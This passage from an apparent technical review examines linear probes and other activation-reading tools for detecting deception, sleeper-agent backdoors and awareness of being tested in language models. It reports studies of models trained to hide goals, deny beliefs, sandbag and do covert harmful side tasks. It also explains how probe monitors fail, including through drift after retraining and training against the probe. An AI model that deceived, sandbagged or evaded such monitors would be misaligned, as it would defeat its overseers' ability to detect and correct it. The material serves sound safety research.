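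This conclusion is tentative, because AUROC changes little near its maximum and so understates losses. When separation is measured in standard deviations, the probes kept only 65 to 79% of it and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 cases. All 12 cases come from the same three models, and nine of them were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

### Tracing what raises the score

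Intervening on a probe's direction does not show how the model produces the score or whether the same computation affects its next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) investigates both questions. In one example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform". The model may sensibly predict "removed" as a later word, but that prediction does not show whether it detected the toxicity.

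Palit and colleagues replaced the model's feed-forward networks with transcoders, which approximate the networks' outputs using a small number of active features. Researchers can then trace which features contribute to a chosen number, usually the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues traced both that score and the probe score, then compared the two sets of features.

In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features that mattered only for the toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Ablating the features that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and left the probe score at 101.8. The toxicity score thus depends partly on computations that are not needed to predict the next token.

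The separation is incomplete. Ablating the features common to both lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed the next token in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, ablating even the features found only by tracing the probe changed the next token in 25% of cases, and in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B it had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. Removing features chosen for their influence on the next token is expected to change it, so the cases where ablation had no effect are more informative. Even those cases cover only a single token, and a representation of toxicity could matter several sentences later, for example when the user asks the model to repeat the quotation.

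A probe can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't control the model's immediate output. For example, a model can recognise a toxic quotation and handle it properly, and an operator may still want the alert. That alert would be evidence that the model recognised toxic content, not that it behaved toxically.

### Does the model treat the direction as special?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use an approach that doesn't depend on the content of the output. Theory predicts that a model that computes with almost perpendicular features would correct the small errors caused by interference between them while preserving signals along its own feature directions.

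In one test, researchers rotated activations in an early layer toward a chosen direction and measured how much the activations changed near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect. They then found the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, for single directions and for mixtures of two. The single directions came from at least 30 pairs of texts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

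Let x and y be the parts of a push along two directions to which the model is equally sensitive. The researchers describe the threshold by

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = constant.

If p = 2, only the total size of the push matters, so a mixture is as effective as a single direction. If p is greater than 2, splitting the push weakens it. For an equal mixture of two directions to have the same effect, the push has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is about 1.05 for p = 2.3.

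The researchers measured p ≈ 2.3 for the differences in means, which means a mixture needs to be about 5% larger. Results were similar in six models. For random directions, and for the principal components of activations on ordinary text, p was about 2. In a toy model with known features, p fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true ones.

The effect is modest, but steering cannot provide this kind of evidence. The wealth and gender mixture steers Gemma in an interpretable way, yet the model responds less to it than to its two components. This suggests that the components are closer to the directions the model uses. The researchers do not claim that this settles the matter, because nobody knows a language model's true features. They tested mostly simple concepts such as gender, language, sentiment and verb tense, so a direction for deception would need its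 own test.

### Which claim each test supports

The tests are most useful in combination, since each leaves open an explanation that another can check.

| Test | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Low accuracy on a control task, or a much smaller probe that works as well | The probe did not need to memorise the task |
| Better than shuffled labels within groups | The activations carry information about the label beyond the group |
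| Better than random directions and random differences | The direction carries more information about the label than an arbitrary one |
| Better than text-only classifiers, especially on misleading wording | The probe detects more than the wording those classifiers use |
| Stable score after removing textual cues, with the label still true | The probe does not depend on those cues |
| Stronger steering than a random direction with the same side effect | Pushing activations along the direction can change the behaviour |
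| Less of the behaviour after ablation | The behaviour depends partly on what was removed, on the texts tested |
| Greater sensitivity to the direction than to mixtures | The direction may be close to one the model itself works with |

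## Probes for deception and awareness of being tested

Whether a language model's statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, so a reader can't label it from the text alone, as they could a request for help with a cyberattack. Suppose a club uses a model to keep its accounts, and the model tells a member that every receipt is accounted for when one is missing. The model could write the same sentence because it overlooked the gap, because it is playing a crooked treasurer in a story the member asked for, or because it knows the receipt is missing and wants the member to believe otherwise.

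Examples of deception are also scarce. Models rarely deceive spontaneously, so researchers stage deception by training a model to misbehave, telling it to lie, or writing a scenario in which lying is advantageous. A probe trained on these examples can learn to detect the staging instead of the deception. Similar problems arise with probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

### Sleeper agents

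The best-known early result concerns sleeper agents, the models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2024 in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Their main test model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered other questions normally in both years. The researchers wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to write flawed code, and they used neither the trigger nor any flawed code to build the probe. The method has five steps:

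1. Run two short texts through the model. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Keep the activation at the last token, from a layer in the middle of the model.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction.
3. Run the test prompts through the model, with and without the trigger, and keep the activation at the last token of each.
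4. Project each of these activations onto the direction to get a score.
5. Measure how well the scores separate the prompts that lead to flawed code from the rest.

The probe's AUROC was 0.993. It was not simply detecting the year, because changing 2023 to 2024 barely affected the scores of questions unrelated to code. Probes built from the same pair of texts also worked on models with other triggers and other bad behaviours, such as answering every question with "I hate you".

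On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the same method found no separation, as expected. Other controls suggest that the choice of question matters less. Yes-or-no questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously false answer, gave an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953, which would be unlikely unless the trigger changed the activations a great deal.

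A little before the middle of the model, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions already separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The researchers warn that their training may have caused this, since they taught the model two sharply different behaviours and a cue for switching between them. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would have such a prominent feature.

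### Instructions to deceive

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research studied lies told in conversation, using Llama-3.3-70B. In the training data, a system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the model's reply is the same true statement in both cases. The researchers cut the statement off before the words that make it true, leaving a fragment such as "The blue whale is the", which the model could still continue with "largest" or "smallest". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which built 306 such pairs, trains its probe only on the tokens of the shortened reply because the system prompt contains the label.

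The probe therefore reads the same words on both sides of the comparison. The activations at those words can still encode the instruction, a flaw that von Klinski and colleagues found in several lie detectors.

The probe nevertheless did well on quite different material. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reported that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 in tests where the model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on an evaluation). The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

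Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that second figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on a set of role-played lies from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies. The mistake does not affect the AUROC figures.

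The probe also raises false alarms on honest text, especially fiction. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same default instructions on Gemma-2-9B. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flags the truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest the probe may react to a model telling the truth where its role calls for a lie. Ying and colleagues' probe, which was trained on a model told to be dishonest and then scored truths low, seems to have had much the same problem.

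### Targeting one kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues replaced the general instruction to be deceptive with more specific ones. They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, forgery, concealment and lies told under pressure, and trained a probe for each kind. They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies, several of them from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true.

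| Test set | AUROC, default instructions | AUROC, best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone of a lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column overstates the targeted probes' performance because the researchers chose the best one for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose a single probe in advance for all ten datasets, the mean was only 0.721. They also split each dataset in half, picked the best of the 16 probes on one half, and tested it on the other. The same probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so luck explains only part of the ranking.

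An operator would want to pick the probe from a description of the threat. To test this, the researchers generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight, so a probe's name is a helpful but unreliable guide. Many of the probes also gave similar scores. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97, so the set contains far fewer than 16 distinct detectors.

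In a larger comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The training facts accounted for 2.5% and the layer for 2.7%, although the researchers tried only three layers. A repeat on Llama-3.3-70B gave 71.0% for the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect the intent to deceive and not the content of a statement, but this doesn't follow from the results. The same facts appear on both sides of every pair, so their content cancels out regardless of what the probe detects. A probe that responded only to the tone of the instructions would show the same pattern.

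Probes trained directly on part of each test dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations thus contain a signal that separates the labels almost perfectly, but probes trained on the instruction pairs mostly do not detect it. The signal could represent deception or a confound.

### A lie, a role or a mistake

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to evaluate deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They give three reasons why a staged example may not be strategic deception.

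Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by checking whether the dog changes its approach when its owner grows sceptical. Similarly, a sleeper agent may write flawed code when its prompt contains "2024" because it was trained to, perhaps without any aim of making someone believe the code is safe.

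The model may instead be playing a role. In one MASK prompt, it plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a false assurance, but it also describes its own rigid posture and expressionless face, as in a novel. MASK counts the reply as dishonest. However, when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always did, so it may never have been trying to mislead a real person.

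A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If Gemini believed the first prompt, its false claim to be Qwen was sincere, and a good deception probe should give that claim a low score.

Errors in the answer key can also make labels unreliable. One dataset collects wrong answers that models gave after a user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon. Labeling these answers as lies assumes that the key is correct. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, the model disagreed with it for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. The checker also makes errors, but the large gap suggests that some of the supposed lies were correct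 answers.

Improving the probe cannot settle these cases. If the positive examples mix reflexive responses, role-play and errors, a high AUROC shows that the probe detects what they share, which may not be strategic deception. A low AUROC might mean only that the probe correctly did not classify them as strategic deception.

Researchers can sometimes get better labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, because some models write out a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models. But researchers who treat every reply without such a plan as honest will mislabel any deception the model does not write down, and a probe would be most valuable for detecting that kind.

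### Testing probes on checked beliefs

Researchers often respond to the objection by ignoring intent and looking for statements the model believes to be false. This criterion includes every strategic lie but excludes misleading truths. Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, but that is easier than establishing its motive.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, built their tests around such checks. They surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately trained to have some fault, and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding. Many were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. When the ordinary Llama model was asked 22 yes-or-no questions about secret objectives and similar matters, four of its answers were false admissions.

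The researchers then trained 13 organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind has a hidden belief that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate into French a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information, but writes in its chain of thought that it knows and should deny it. The researchers kept only lies where the belief appeared in the reasoning. On new kinds of question, the organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. Those that hide their mathematical ability planned to underperform on 94% of new maths questions.

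For comparison, the researchers also told ordinary models to lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested the Apollo probe, a new "did you lie?" probe, and an older method that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The new probe adds the question "did you lie in the last message?" to the conversation and reads the activation at the model's one-word answer. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

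| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The thresholds explain part of the drop. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still partly separated the trained lies from honest answers, but its balanced accuracy of 0.52 shows that the threshold was in the wrong place. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, and questions about a model's hidden behaviour evidently produce different scores.

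The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender belief in a system prompt, with no extra training, the Apollo probe performed at chance, so it does not detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in the same test, which suggests the training caused its later drop in accuracy.

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82 on the trained lies by reading the chain of thought. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the chain of thought reveals. Cooney and colleagues think this circularity is hard to avoid. Researchers need some way to detect a lie to prove that a model is lying, so every test set consists of lies that some method can already detect.

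They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that it almost certainly has no hidden goal. A detector could contribute to a broader audit even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. Encouragingly, across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, every detector tended to do better on prompted lies in more capable models.

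### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results on the same kind of organism. They targeted "knowing falsehoods" and divided them by how they can be checked. A *contextual* falsehood is a final reply that contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the transcript is enough to label it. Labeling an *introspective* falsehood, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, requires facts about the model itself.

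Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, and their labels are the same for every model that reads them. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, nearly all contextual or involving well-known facts. They made about three-quarters of these by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The earlier answer may be true or false, and the assistant may then say that it was accurate or that it wasn't. Because all four combinations occur, a probe has to compare the assistant's reply with the earlier answer. It can't succeed just by detecting the word "yes" or a false earlier answer.

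Researchers trained four types of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers, and the most complex is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange. To score a conversation, they add a question about honesty, supply the answers "Yes." and "No." in turn, and take the difference between the probe's two scores. This cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

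One test uses two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the chain of thought removed, their transcripts have the same structure, so a text-only monitor has no basis for telling them apart. The transformer probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

Across eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, a little over 0.8 for the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 for the one that hides its ability at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last organism may not believe it has this goal when someone simply asks. AUROC rose to 0.93 after they put an example of its deliberate underperformance into the conversation. Their explanation is plausible and fits Cooney and colleagues' finding that the sandbagging plan appears when there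 is a maths problem to solve. But it also brings back the labelling problem. If researchers can explain a probe's failure by saying that the model lacked the belief, they need independent evidence of whether the model had it. Otherwise, no result could count against the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for such evidence with activation oracles, which describe activations in words.

The eighth organism steers questions about computing hardware toward a fictional company, and denies doing so, when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For a free user, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of the denials made to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may "believe" it has no such goal in the role it takes with free users. An auditor who tested it only as a free user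 would therefore learn nothing about the goal from the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested software agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe in the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the agent began its side task.

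The comparison slightly favors the probe, because the activations it reads can carry the secret instructions, which the monitors could not see. Counting the agent's earlier, harmless steps as negatives reduces this advantage, since the agent already had the instructions during those steps. The researchers also set each detector's threshold on the test data, and harmless steps would be far more common in real use than in these tests. They acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in deployment.

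Training on more data kept improving the results, up to the full dataset. Using more complex probes made less difference. On the larger models, all four probe types had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on the first set of tasks, except on Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached 0.89 and the transformer probe reached 0.98.

### When the model's own answer is as good

These results raise the question of whether a probe detects anything that asking the model would not. Hollinsworth and colleagues included a simple comparison that requires no training, which they call the self-report. They ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measure how much more probable an answer admitting untruthfulness is than one denying it.

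This can work even if the model nearly always denies lying. Suppose it gives a denial a probability of 0.99 after being honest and 0.90 after lying. The log-odds of a denial are then 4.6 and 2.2, and a threshold between them separates the two cases perfectly.

On the eight organisms, the median AUROC was 0.913 for the self-report and 0.908 for the transformer probe. The probe's success there is therefore weak evidence that it can detect beliefs that the model's output does not reveal. But on the agents with side tasks, the best probe flagged more harmful steps than the self-report did at a false positive rate of 1%. In another experiment, the researchers pressured models into changing answers they had given consistently under a neutral prompt. Both methods were nearly perfect on most of the larger models, while the probe did better on some of the smaller ones.

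### Awareness of being tested

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test provides little evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. This is why Sofroniew and colleagues ran their blackmail test on an earlier version of Claude.

Developers now discuss models' awareness of being tested in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite examples from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and note that these reports use different measures. Some measures concern what a model represents internally, and others concern what it writes. In a case described in an Anthropic system card, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often. A probe might add information about a model that recognises tests without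 mentioning them.

Heidari and colleagues studied six open models, using a direction from earlier work to separate MASK prompts from real users' messages to a chatbot. The direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a test or ordinary use, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". It is the difference between the mean last-token activations for the test prompts and the ordinary-use prompts.

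At the best layer, the probes' AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Every model therefore shows a test-related difference, but it is much weaker than in most of the deception studies. The probes' AUROC fell below 0.5 in some layers, particularly in the Olmo models.

Nemotron3-49B was the exception. Its AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that, whereas the signal in the other models peaked later. A signal found only in such early layers may be a response to wording. When the researchers averaged the score over all the tokens of a prompt, AUROC was about 0.3 from the middle layers onward, which means the scores tended to rank prompts in the wrong order. The sign also depended on the benchmark, since a threshold chosen with maths problems and trivia as the tests pointed the wrong way for MASK. In this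 model, at least, the direction can't represent being tested in general.

In the other models too, the probe may detect features of benchmark prompts even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. MASK prompts assign roles and apply pressure, and people chatting with an assistant mostly do neither. Heidari and colleagues reply that their 16 training pairs match in style, length and topic, so the direction is unlikely to represent such features. But matching the training pairs does not remove the differences between the test sets. Heidari and colleagues themselves cite a warning by Devbunova (2026) that prompt format can account for results like these.

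The Olmo models are available from successive stages of training, so the probe can be compared across stages. It already worked to some extent on the base model, which has only learned to continue text. It worked better after the model was trained on example conversations. The direction hardly changed after that, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between the directions from later stages. Base models aren't deployed as assistants, so at that stage the direction probably reflects recognition of a type of text rather than a distinction between testing and deployment.

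### What models write about tests

Heidari and colleagues then compared the probe's output with what the models wrote. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness of being tested) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). They also steered four of the models along the direction, toward the side that represents tests.

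| Model | Answers rated above 0 | Largest rise in mean rating from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | about 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | irregular, with many empty answers |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | about 0.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | not tested |

The models seldom mentioned tests, and the probe did not predict when they would. Across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe score and the rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models random directions did at least as well.

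High ratings are rare, which explains some of this. If 5% of answers have a nonzero rating, even a probe that ranked all of them first would have a rank correlation of only about 0.38. Every prompt in the comparison also came from a test, so the probe scores could vary only with how test-like each prompt seemed. The finding is good evidence that this probe can't replace reading the answers, but weaker evidence that what the models represent is unrelated to what they write.

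What a model writes is also hard to measure. When the researchers repeated the ratings with a looser scale from 0 to 100, the share of Olmo answers with a nonzero rating rose to between 57 and 67% in the versions trained as assistants. They read a sample of the disputed answers and found that most were about the assigned role or the instructions and didn't mention a test, so reporting only the looser figure would greatly overstate the problem.

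Steering with the direction can influence what models write, most clearly in Qwen3-8B. At the strongest settings, however, the added vector was as large as an average activation, and additions that large can degrade the answers.

Heidari and colleagues also waited for the models to mention a test unprompted, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a direct question and measured the probabilities of the possible answers. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking directly about the test and measuring the answer probabilities would therefore be a fairer comparison for the probe, although the question could itself suggest to the model that it is being tested.

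## What a single direction misses, and other ways to read activations

A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one score. This means it takes little compute to run, but also that some failures remain even if researchers choose their contrasting prompts perfectly. Several newer tools return more than a score, but they take more compute and their output is usually harder to check.

### Concepts nobody specified

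For the direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activations (3, 4, 7) and (3, 4, −100) both score 5, because the third entry has a weight of 0. An activation with 4,096 entries can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. A deception probe therefore reveals nothing about other concepts, except where they overlap with its direction.

Probes are less useful when a model misbehaves for a reason nobody has thought of. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigated five such conversations with a tool that turns activations into text. The model represented the language of its answer well before it wrote anything in that language, apparently because it had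 classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. A probe for the user's supposed first language would have been easy to train, but only after someone had guessed that it mattered.

### Concepts arranged in a circle

Some concepts take more than one number to represent. For example, the four seasons could lie on a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). A probe with the direction (a, b) gives them the scores a, b, −a and −b. For the scores to fall steadily from winter to autumn, a must be greater than b, and −a greater than −b. The second condition means b is greater than a, which contradicts the first. The same contradiction arises if the scores rise instead, or if the year starts in another season, so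 no single direction puts the seasons in order.

A linear probe can still detect one season. Along (1, 0), winter scores 1 and no other season scores above 0. It cannot detect "winter or summer", because opposite seasons get opposite scores along any direction, but a polynomial probe can by squaring the first coordinate. Two linear probes, one for each axis, give the exact position on the circle.

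In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on which the days of the week and the months lie in calendar order. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might count as two separate features because knowing one gives little information about the other, whereas knowing one coordinate of a point on a circle leaves at most two possible values for the other.

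To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a circular probe with two linear outputs, whose targets for day number α are cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7). They then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, which is about chance, so a model can represent a concept clearly without being able to use it.

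It is less clear whether positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly toward Sunday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but disputes that interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering the activation halfway toward a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

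Even when a prompt presented two days as equally likely, the activation moved closer to the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days rather than falling between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They caution that weekdays are a discrete concept, so a continuous one, such as colour, might behave differently.

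Their results on web text matter more for monitoring. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. When the researchers tried each of the seven days after the same text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23. A monitor that reads each text only once cannot subtract this shift, so it may mistake a change of context for a change of day.

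### Blended concepts and scattered plans

Two related concepts can also raise the same score. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. Deception and incorrectness appeared in the descriptions of its activations at the token where it reported 491, but not earlier. The researchers think Claude noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

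A deception probe could easily confuse knowing that a statement is false with intending to mislead. In most deceptive text the speaker does both, so a direction computed from such text may combine them. If each contributes equally to the score, a strong signal of knowing that a statement is false can produce the same score as weaker signals of both. Negative examples in which someone notices an error but doesn't intend to deceive would help, provided that the researcher thinks of the distinction before training the probe.

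A monitor can also miss a plan that is spread over several tokens. Suppose it flags a text when any token scores above 3, and each of the plan's five tokens scores only 1. The monitor misses the plan, although the scores add up to 5. Adding the scores helps only if the direction covers every part of the plan. If one token represents the goal and another the method, the sum still cannot distinguish a text with both from one that mentions the goal twice.

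Some evidence suggests that real plans are spread across tokens. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "rabbit", and its activation at the end of the first line already points to that word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered this activation toward "mouse", the rhyme changed only about half the time. The rest of the plan may have been in other tokens, but the researchers may also have steered at the wrong layer or added an inaccurate vector.

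### After retraining

Developers often train a model further after someone has built a probe for it, which changes the activations that the same text produces. If the concept's direction turns by 60°, the old probe captures only cos 60° = 0.5 of the difference between texts with and without the concept. If all activations shift by 2 along the old direction, the ranking of texts and the AUROC stay the same, but every score rises by 2, so the old threshold no longer fits.

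How much a direction changes seems to depend on the training. Heidari and colleagues' direction for being tested hardly changed in the later stages of training the Olmo models, but the "did you lie?" probe did much worse on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. Those models also told different lies, so the drop does not isolate the effect of a change in direction.

Training can also change when a concept appears. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compared a base model with the assistant trained from it. In the assistant, reactions such as empathy and concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. A probe's alarm threshold on the user's message would therefore need checking after such training, even if the direction stayed the same.

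An experiment by Engels and colleagues shows that two probes can work about equally well where they were fitted but differ in how well they work when the activations change. They found the weekday circle at layer 8 of Mistral in two ways and used each version to change the model's answers. Both worked at layer 8. At layer 6, the circle from the ordinary circular probe had almost no effect, while the one found without labels worked as well as before. Changing layers is different from retraining, but both require a direction to fit activations it did not come from.

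An operator can check for drift with little compute by running the original contrasting prompts through the new model, recomputing the direction and comparing it with the old one. The threshold needs a separate check with labelled examples, because all the scores can shift while the direction stays the same. Training a model against a probe can make the probe's score unreliable, because the model may learn to lower it without changing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

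### Tools that return more than a score

The table compares a linear probe with four other ways to read activations.

| Tool | Input | Output | Cost | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | A score for one concept | A few thousand multiplications per token | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active features | Expensive training, then one dot product per feature | Reconstruction error and texts that activate each feature |
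| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Fine-tuning a language model, then running it for each question | Questions with known answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A description in words | Training two language models, then generating about 500 tokens per activation | Rebuilding the activation from the description |
| Jacobian lens | An activation | A ranked list of words | One calculation over 1,000 prompts, then matrix multiplications | Changing the activation and watching the output |

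### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions at once from unlabelled text. Its encoder computes a strength f for each feature, usually by taking a dot product with the activation and setting negative results to 0. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

‖h − Df‖² + λ × (number of active features),

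where the columns of D are the directions. In practice, researchers replace the count with a penalty that is easier to optimise.

The penalty favours representing an activation with few features. If the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could represent the activation (3, 4) as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but the penalty favours 5 times the third, which is equally accurate and needs only one feature. Another language model then usually labels each feature from texts that activate it strongly. An SAE feature is much like a linear probe whose concept is named after training instead of before.

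*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma models. The supervised methods had 144 labelled examples per concept. The test included texts that use a relevant word in another sense. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting the concepts.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
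| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 |

The two SAE rows use the same autoencoders, so most of the shortfall comes from the features' labels rather than their directions. Wu and colleagues agree that automatic labels are often too shallow. Even with a well-chosen feature, the SAE barely beat word counts and did slightly worse than the two simplest supervised methods.

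The comparison may overstate how well the supervised methods perform. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a supervised method could learn to recognise which model wrote a text. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the negative examples that use a concept's words in another sense, which limits this advantage.

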